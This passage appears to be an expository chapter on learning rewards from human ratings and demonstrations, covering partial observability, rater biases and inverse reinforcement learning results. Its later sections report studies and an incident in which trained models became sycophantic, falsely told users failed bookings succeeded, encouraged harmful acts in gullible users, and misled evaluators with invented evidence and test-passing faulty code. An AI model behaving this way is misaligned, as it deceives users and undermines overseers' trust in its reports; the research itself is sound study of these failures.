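A rater may also be wrong about what the agent did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) cite the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it from video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the broader point that human feedback favours whatever is easy to judge.

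*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a program learns from a rater who sees only part of what the agent did. It assumes that she forms a belief about what probably happened and compares runs by their average return under that belief. If the program assumes she saw everything, it learns how good each run looks to her rather than how good it is. Training an agent on these learned rewards therefore rewards it for making its runs look good.

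The delivery robot can illustrate this with ratings. The dry path is worth 5 and the muddy path 2. A camera records the robot at the depot and at the door but misses everything in between, and the owner thinks that the robot takes the muddy path one time in three. She gives every such recording its expected return:

⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 2 = 4

The program gets the robot's path from the robot's own log, so it records a value of 4 for both the muddy path and the dry path. The robot therefore has no incentive to avoid mud. More recordings from the same camera won't change this.

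Lang and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its surroundings, because she could then judge the policy correctly on average without watching the agent. Few raters are in that position.

### When the reward can still be recovered

Now suppose that the program knows what the owner believed. If she has also seen one complete recording of the dry path and rated it 5, the program can write

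⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × x = 4

and solve for the value of the muddy path, x = 2. It recovers the right answer from a rating of a run that the owner never properly saw.

Without the complete recording, the program has one equation and two unknowns. Values of 5 for dry and 2 for mud fit, but so do 4 and 4, or 2 and 8. With the last pair, the program would send the robot through the mud. A correct model of the owner's belief is therefore not enough on its own.

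Lang and colleagues prove a general condition for when comparisons can determine the return function. If a change to the returns of some runs leaves the rater's expected return the same for everything she could observe, her comparisons can't reveal it. But the program can rule out the change if no reward function for individual states would produce the changed returns. If every such change can be ruled out this way, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains however much data the program has.

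Two of their examples illustrate the difference. In both, an agent installs software and the person sees only a log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed them, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes and the ambiguity remains. In the second, the ordinary log doesn't mention a package if the agent installs it successfully or skips it. A detailed log shows which happened but annoys the person. The only undetectable change doesn't correspond to any reward function, so her choices are enough to resolve the ambiguity.

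Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person, using two settings for each. A program that assumed she saw everything chose the wrong behaviour in all four cases. A program that knew her beliefs chose the best behaviour in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained.

In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small depends on how much the hidden events affect the rater's judgements. If the program assumes that the owner put the chance of mud at 40% when she really put it at one in three, it infers a value of 2.5 for the muddy path instead of 2. But if she thought the chance of mud was only 5%, she would rate the unseen run 4.85. Assuming 6% would then also give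 a value of 2.5, and assuming 3% would give 0.

The program can lack information too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a program that must estimate the hidden state of the world using a flawed model. More comparisons reduce the sampling error in the learned reward but not the error caused by the model.

### Modelling what raters think they saw

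Lang and colleagues concede that people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore assume that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as how muddy the robot got and how late it was. They model her rating as the sum of the features she believes were present, each weighted by how much she cares about it. If the program is given her belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute her praise to holding the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

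This approach also covers raters who see everything but can't evaluate it. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who reads every line of a mathematical proof but may still be wrong about whether it is correct.

The program can recover the return of every run if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the owner always assumes that a robot is late in fixed proportion to how muddy it is. The program can then learn from her ratings how much she minds the combination, but not how much she minds each part, so it can't value a run that was muddy but on time. If she sometimes believes that a robot was muddy but on time, the program can learn how much she minds each. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when its beliefs can be combined to produce every mixture of features that real runs could have.

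The program can use different features from the rater's, as long as its model can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and is also complete. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't try this.

Lang and colleagues mention two remedies that are more direct. One is to combine many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on complete records. The complete records could make the other ratings usable, much as the single complete recording of the dry path did. The other is to let the rater ask the agent about whatever she couldn't see, though this works only if she can rely on the answers.

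## The view that behaviour is better evidence than ratings

Raters can neglect how long a run lasted, use a scale unevenly, score progress instead of quality and misjudge what the robot was able to do. One response is to watch what people do instead of asking for their judgements. The owner of the delivery robot may struggle to put a number on how much she minds mud, but when she carries the parcel herself she has to pick a path, and her choice is evidence of how much she minds it.

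### The case for behaviour

When the owner walks five dry squares instead of two muddy ones, she spends extra time and effort, which suggests that avoiding the mud is worth that much to her. She could give the muddy run a low rating without any such effort. Economists reason the same way when they infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called *revealed preference*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this method as a reasonable approximation in many cases but warn against taking it too far.

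Learning from behaviour also requires no rating scale, so it avoids the biases of severity, central tendency and drifting standards. An owner who is delivering a parcel isn't teaching anyone, so she has no reason to reward effort or raise her standards as a learner improves. This second advantage holds only for things she would have done anyway. If she walks the route to show the robot the way, she may exaggerate whatever she wants it to notice.

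A single demonstration can also rule out many alternatives. Suppose the walk to the door has ten junctions with two ways to go at each, which makes 1,024 possible routes. One walk picks out one route, so it can convey up to 10 bits of information, while a comparison conveys at most 1 bit and a rating with three categories at most 1.6. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) also describes a comparison as much less informative than a demonstration. But if she turned left at half the junctions out of habit, those turns are little evidence of what she values, and the walk conveys less than 10 bits about it.

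### What each source requires

Burchfiel and colleagues compare their score-based method with traditional IRL on five points:

| | Learning from scores | Traditional IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Scores runs | Performs the task |
| What she must do nearly perfectly | Scoring | Performing |
| Whose dynamics the program must know | The robot's | The robot's and the person's |
| When the program must work out a best policy | Once, after it has found the rewards | While it searches for the rewards, and again afterwards |
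| What it recovers | The person's reward function | A reward function that would produce her behaviour |

The last row matters most for a robot that will work in new surroundings, where a reward function that explains everything the owner did can still fail.

But the entry for scores in the last row depends on the second row. If the owner takes off points for tedium, the program recovers a reward function that matches her scores but is no closer to what she wants than one that matches her walking. So the better source depends on what the person does well. For example, someone who cycles to work every day may choose a good route without being able to say how good any other route is.

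### How behaviour misleads

People's behaviour departs from noisy rationality in ways that don't average out. Suppose the owner's direct route passes a café. She cares more about the delivery, but finds it hard to resist a coffee within reach. If she doesn't foresee this, she takes the direct route and ends up in the café; if she does, she walks round the block. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but a program that assumes noisy rationality would conclude from the first walk that coffee matters more to her than the delivery, and from the second that she dislikes the café.

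Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulate both kinds of person in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both behave as they do because of a form of short-sightedness in which preferences change as a reward gets closer. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they sometimes take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110.

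Attitudes to risk can also mislead a program. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people consistently took or avoided risks, depending on what they stood to gain or lose, even when this was the worse choice. They also cite a study suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. This second finding may not involve any bias. A driver may trust her own reactions more than the car's, or find it more frightening to be a passenger. Her driving, though good evidence of how she likes to drive, is then poor evidence of how she wants the car to drive, which she could show by rating the car.

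False beliefs are a third source of error. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program that assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish these cases. A program that attributed the missed deadline to short-sightedness instead might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that he could write it again.

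### Every reward function fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the program can't work out the person's biases from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner picks the best policy, and a biased one picks something else. The program observes only the resulting policy.

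Suppose the program knows for certain that the owner takes the dry path. Each of these pairs predicts it:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| −4 for mud, −1 for a dry square, +10 for delivery | Picks the path with the highest return |
| +4 for mud, +1 for a dry square, −10 for delivery | Picks the path with the lowest return |
| 0 for everything | Takes the dry path whatever the rewards are |
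| 1 for each step she actually takes, 0 for any other | Takes the best next step without looking ahead |

The third row is enough for the proof, because a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy is compatible with any reward function. The second row is more worrying in practice, because a robot that maximised those rewards would prefer the muddy path, and would rather never deliver the parcel than take either path.

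In ordinary IRL, an experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by watching the person in new settings, but that doesn't help here. If we reverse both the sign of the reward function and the direction in which the planner works, the two changes cancel, so the first two rows make the same predictions about the owner in every setting. The robot also has no safe policy if every reward function remains possible. For any policy it adopts, at least one reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

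Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. The third and fourth rows need little more than a description of what the owner does, which any pair that predicts her behaviour must contain. The second row needs only two more minus signs than the first. For a real person, an accurate pair would also have to specify her biases in detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

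They conjecture, but don't prove, that the accurate pair is more complex than the empty ones. In support, they point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as rational. The results also assume a programming language that can briefly express steps such as reversing a sign. But the tie between a reward function and its negative doesn't depend on the conjecture.

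### Ratings face the same problem

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss only behaviour, but their argument also applies to ratings if we replace the planner with a rule that turns a reward function into scores.

| Rater | Value of muddy run to her | Value of dry run to her | Rule | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 5 | Reports the value | 2 and 5 |
| Inverted | −2 | −5 | Reports the value with its sign reversed | 2 and 5 |

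These two people want opposite things but will give identical scores to every run. Nobody thinks the inverted rater is realistic, but more realistic pairs raise the same difficulty. A person who loses 2 points of value per dry square and scores honestly gives the same scores as one who loses 1 point per dry square and deducts another point for each out of boredom, so collecting more ratings would not distinguish them.

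Burchfiel and colleagues point out that their method makes no assumption about whether people maximise or minimise their rewards, so someone who acts to minimise them can't mislead it. It does assume that scores approximate returns, which rules out raters who give high scores to the runs they dislike. Ruling them out is reasonable if the experimenter says that 5 is the best score, because we can then expect raters to use it for runs they like. Such instructions don't stop boredom from biasing the scores.

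Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody can learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

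Shah and colleagues consider three that a program could use:

- *The person plans in the same way in similar tasks.* This excludes a planner that behaves sensibly in one place and arbitrarily in the next, but it leaves the inverted planner in play.
- *The person is close to optimal.* This breaks the tie, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome is as far from optimal as possible.
- *The program knows what the person wants in some tasks.* If she wants to avoid mud on a particular errand and does avoid it, she isn't inverted, and her mistakes on that errand are evidence of her biases.

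Each of these assumptions has a counterpart for ratings. A program can assume that a rater uses the scale in the same way for similar runs, that her scores mostly follow her values, or that the value of a few test runs to her is already known.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether these assumptions are enough for a program to learn a person's biases. They represented the planner as a neural network that does approximate planning. The program can adjust the network until it reproduces someone's behaviour under known rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

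They simulated 12 demonstrators. Six made no random errors: an optimal one, the two café-goers, one who could see only nearby rewards, one who was overconfident about where each move would lead and one who was underconfident. The other six had the same tendencies but also made random errors. The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. The program received 8,000 demonstrations, each giving the demonstrator's policy for a whole grid.

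One version of the program was given the rewards in 7,000 grids, used them to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. A second version was given no rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of demonstrators.

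| What the program did | No random errors | Random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed a noisily rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned the planner, without that starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
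| Assumed an optimal demonstrator, with exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming one, but the last row shows how much using a neural network hurt the results. With demonstrators who made no random errors, exact planning earned 96%, even though the program assumed all six were optimal and five were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and they expected better networks to change this. Their conclusion fits the first column better than the second, where exact planning with the wrong assumption did far worse than learning.

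The fifth row is a practical example of the impossibility result. Without the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal, the program learned almost worthless rewards. Yet this version predicted behaviour better than any other. When the experimenters moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A developer who chose between these two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worse rewards.

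All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a constant bias is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Fitting one number instead

A more modest approach keeps the noisily rational model and only estimates how rational the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers often set the rationality parameter β to 1. They propose a calibration stage instead, in which the experimenter tells the person which rewards to pursue, watches how well she does, and picks the β that makes her choices most probable.

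The value of β matters because a program that overestimates it gives slips too much weight. Suppose the owner's true penalty for a muddy square is 4 points, but she absent-mindedly takes the muddy path once. The program compares the true penalty with a penalty of 2, under which the muddy path would be better. At β = 0.5, her slip multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong penalty by 3.4. At β = 1 the factor is 15, and at β = 3 it is about 7,700. Underestimating β is safer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes a mistake, her true reward function remains among the best fits whatever β the program uses, so a low value mostly makes the program less confident.

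They also simulated people with systematic biases moving around a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for short-sighted people and for people who attend mainly to the most intense moment of a path, much as in the peak-end rule. When a simulated person had both biases, a robot using the default β lost 37% of what it could have gained over random behaviour. It lost 11% with a fitted β and 5% with a perfect model of the biases, though these last two figures are within each other's margins of error.

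Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chances of good outcomes. A lower β makes the program give each act less weight, but does not indicate which way the act is wrong. If every act is biased in the same direction, the program's estimate of the reward still becomes biased that way, only more slowly.

In a study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Using the fitted β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The results show that a program using both should not assume the same β for each. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by giving participants slippery controls, so comparisons may not be more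 reliable in general.

Their simulations also qualify the claim that a demonstration conveys more than a comparison. This held for careful people, but a comparison conveyed more when people were careless, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback. A careless demonstrator usually takes one of the many routes that reveal little about her rewards. The designer of a comparison can leave those routes out and offer two that differ on the point in question.

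### Biases that affect only one source

Ghosal and colleagues argue that false beliefs about dynamics distort demonstrations but not comparisons between finished runs. A person demonstrating a task has to predict what each move will do, whereas a person comparing two recorded runs can see what the moves did.

They didn't test this claim, which holds only if the rater judges outcomes rather than decisions. Gong and Zhang's simulated person, who confused up and down, misled both programs that learned from her ratings and programs that learned from her steering.

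Short-sightedness can affect both comparisons and demonstrations, even when people judge outcomes. Someone who gives little weight to the later part of a run will undervalue a good ending when she watches a recording, just as she neglects it when she plans. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons led to good rewards over a narrower range of short-sightedness than demonstrations did, even when the program had a perfect model of the bias. Fitting β still helped within that range.

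### How accurate must the model of the person be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model can distort the reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

Hong and colleagues show that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person behaves almost exactly as the program's model predicts but has one quirk. If her reward function lies at one extreme, she becomes vastly more likely to choose actions within a tiny interval, and the single action in the data falls in that interval. A program whose model includes the quirk would infer the extreme reward function, while one whose model omits it might infer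 something near the opposite. Hong and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, because the quirk has to affect the same actions that happen to be in the data.

The encouraging result is a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average *KL divergence* between the person's real policy and the program's model of it. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the reward function varies. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.1, the limit is 0.4, and halving D halves the limit.

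The limit requires that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never turn her towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this limit.

They then tested more natural errors. In grids where the simulated person was short-sighted or underestimated the chance of a slip, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that modelled them as experts would infer the wrong location. The researchers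 trained a policy to imitate the players and gave the program a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more closely a model resembled the players, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

These models all lay on a straight line that ended at the right answer, but a developer improving a model has no such line to follow. The limit also assumes that a correct model and the available data would identify a single reward function, which leaves out the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. D compares the real and modelled policies under the person's true rewards, so a developer can't calculate it without already knowing what the person wants. The developer can't rely instead on how well the model predicts the person's actions under the inferred rewards, as the worst-performing planner in Shah and colleagues' experiment showed. The limit that Burchfiel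 and colleagues proved for scores has the same weakness.

### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

A program can use more than one source. Bıyık and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts with one or more demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. The demonstrations give each candidate reward function a starting probability, and the answers adjust it. In most of their experiments, the program gave demonstrations a β of 0.02, compared with 1 for comparisons, so each demonstration shifted the probabilities only slightly.

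Bıyık and colleagues prove that a program gets the most information by collecting demonstrations before it asks questions, because it can't choose what a demonstration will reveal but can choose its questions in light of one. One version of DemPref also looks for questions that people can answer easily. A program that ignored this might try to find out how fast a car should merge into traffic by asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better, which would narrow down the possibilities if anyone could answer it. This version of DemPref stops asking when no question is worth the effort of answering.

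In simulations, the program learned as much from one demonstration and ten comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing a spacecraft but worse for a robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give. The poorer demonstrations led the program to give high probability to the wrong reward functions, and the comparisons then had to correct this error.

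Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person tried IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and preferred that system for future use, though they didn't find it significantly easier. Many had trouble steering the arm. IRL often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, so when the obstacle was closer in the test than in training, the robot sometimes didn't try to reach the goal.

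The result favours adding comparisons to demonstrations. It doesn't show that the demonstration helped, because nobody in this part of the study trained the arm with comparisons alone.

Arenz and Neumann, in *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, also use ratings. Their program searches for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations while agreeing with every comparison and every rating. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, such as three and four stars, there must be a level of return that no three-star run exceeds and no four-star run falls below. The program therefore uses only the order of the ratings.

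In a simulated 8-by-8 grid, the program started with two demonstrations and came close to the true rewards once it was given enough ratings or comparisons. It needed many because the runs were random, and only about 60 of 10,000 comparisons affected the final answer. All the feedback was correct, and the method depends on that. A demonstration can be slightly wrong without much harm, but the program treats each rating as an absolute requirement. If a bored rater gave the dry path fewer stars than the muddy one, that rating would overrule any number of demonstrations that took the dry path.

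### When two sources correct each other

Two sources can correct each other only if they go wrong in different ways. Even then, the program needs a way to tell which is more reliable on the point at issue. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether the owner loses 1 point for each dry square, which is the truth, or 2 points, which would make the muddy path better. She is impatient when carrying a parcel, so she takes the muddy path. The program then has her compare recordings of the two paths.

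| Recording she prefers | β for her walk | β for her comparison | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 1 | 2.3 to 1 for the wrong answer |
| Dry | 0.1 | 1 | 6 to 1 for the right answer |
| Muddy | 1 | 1 | 345 to 1 for the wrong answer |
| Muddy | 0.1 | 1 | 24 to 1 for the wrong answer |

In the first two rows, her impatience affects only the walk. Her comparison contradicts the walk, and the program reaches the right answer if calibration has shown that her walks are unreliable. In the last two rows, she finds long recordings as tedious as long walks, so her walk and her comparison agree. The program treats them as independent evidence, although the same impatience produced both, and becomes much more confident than either alone would make it.

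Comparing demonstrations with ratings could help correct errors that affect only one of them, such as clumsy controls in demonstrations or severity in ratings. Errors of memory are less promising candidates because they can affect both. Most of the students in Kahneman and colleagues' cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer, more painful trial, and their choices agreed closely with their judgements of discomfort. Because the two sources agreed, a program comparing them would not have detected the error and would have learned that people prefer an extra 30 seconds of cold water.

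Ratings might also help with biased planners. Shah and colleagues' most successful program needed some tasks whose rewards it already knew. An owner could supply those rewards by rating the outcomes of a few simple errands, and the program could then compare her ratings with how she carries out the same errands herself. If she rates the dry route higher but keeps taking the muddy one, the program can learn that she is impatient and allow for it in errands she has never rated. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues tried this. It would fail if she were equally impatient when rating, because her ratings would then match her behaviour and the program would infer that she had no bias.

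Calibration tasks can catch some of the errors that behaviour and ratings share. The experimenter could tell the owner that for the next hour mud costs $4 a square and dry ground $1, then ask her to walk a route and rate recordings. If she takes the muddy path and also prefers the muddy recording, both her behaviour and her rating are wrong under the costs the experimenter set. The test assumes that she is as impatient when the experimenter's money is at stake as she is with her own parcel.

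## What happens when an agent is trained to earn biased ratings

A calibration task can measure a person's errors on the runs an experimenter shows her, but an agent in training goes on to produce different runs. It shifts towards whatever behaviour earns more reward, which can include behaviour that people overrate. An error that affects one rating in a hundred, or that averages zero across a dataset, can therefore shape most of what the trained agent does.

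### Why the best-rated run is overrated

Suppose a robot produces 100 runs and a developer keeps the one with the highest rating. The runs' true quality and the rater's errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

Each rating is the sum of quality and error, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected rating is 3.55. Quality and error have the same variance, so each accounts for half of that rating on average, and the winner's expected quality is 1.77. A developer who could see quality directly would pick a run with an expected quality of 2.51.

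The errors average zero across all the runs, so an audit of randomly chosen ratings would find nothing wrong. But the winner's error is positive on average, because the developer picked the run with the highest rating and positive errors raise ratings. The gap between rating and quality grows with the number of runs. The best-rated of 10 runs has an expected rating of 2.18 and quality of 1.09, while the best-rated of 10,000 has an expected rating of 5.45 and quality of 2.72.

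More raters help if their errors are independent. The table shows the effect of averaging several ratings for each of the 100 runs.

| Raters per run | Error | Winner's average rating | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10 | Independent | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| 100 | Independent | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 100 | Half of the variance shared | 3.08 | 2.04 |
| 100 | Entirely shared | 3.55 | 1.77 |

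Having a new rater score the winner would also expose independent errors, because her rating would average 1.77 instead of 3.55. If she shares the first rater's bias, her rating will also average 3.55.

In this example, more searching still improves quality, but only half as fast as it improves ratings. The result is worse when the errors favour bad behaviour. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong but flatter the user, and raters always prefer them. The best-rated answer will then be one of these wrong, flattering answers 4% of the time when there are four to choose from, 63% of the time with 100, and 99% of the time with 500.

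### Answers that agree with the user

For a language model, the response is the trajectory and a thumbs-up is the rating. The best-documented bias in these ratings favours *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes sycophancy more common.

An idealised version of training multiplies the model's initial probability of giving each answer by exp(pressure × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the learned reward gives every agreeing answer 1 point more than every correction. With a pressure of 1, the trained model will agree 40% of the time, and with a pressure of 3, 83% of the time. A model that starts with a 0% chance of agreeing will stay at 0%, because zero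 multiplied by anything is zero.

The extra point comes from the people who compared the answers. Shapira and colleagues show that whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average *log-odds* across pairs of answers. The log-odds for a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that people choose the agreeing answer to the chance that they choose the correction. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. For example, if people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward will favour correction.

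Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

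So the reward models mostly scored truthful answers higher, and in those cases stronger selection made answers more truthful. The test doesn't show where the preference for agreement came from, because the researchers collected no ratings of their own. Nearly every thumbs-up given to a chatbot comes from the person who asked the question. The researchers conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the asker is also the rater, since someone with a false belief is likely to approve of an answer that shares it.

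### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

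The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

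OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The ratings are therefore a likely but unproven cause, and OpenAI doesn't say how much weight they had.

It is clearer why OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. The users in the trial were new raters, but the model had been trained to please people like them, so their ratings could confirm that it was popular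 without revealing the bias.

### Training against simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied this kind of training in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations.

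They used four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them, within a few rounds:

- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
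- Users asked whether to try something risky, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings.
- Users revealed their political opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme they were.

At first, every simulated user rewarded these answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding them, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

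Such a small minority can have this effect because the model can learn to treat it differently. Suppose that 2% of users are gullible, and that bad advice gains 1 point from a gullible user and loses 1 from anyone else. A model that gave bad advice to everyone would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average, so training would discourage it. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give bad advice only to gullible users and gain 0.02 points on average, so training would encourage that. Averaging over many raters doesn't protect the minority, because the model can give each group the answers that group overrates.

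Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the change. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all these models are now old, and none of the ratings came from real people. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

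### Evaluators who became more often wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests, and they earned more money for correct decisions.

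The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how human judgements changed after training.

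| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. Once the models had been trained with the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were also harder to read.

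In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the text at all, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up answering almost every question with the same letter, A or B.

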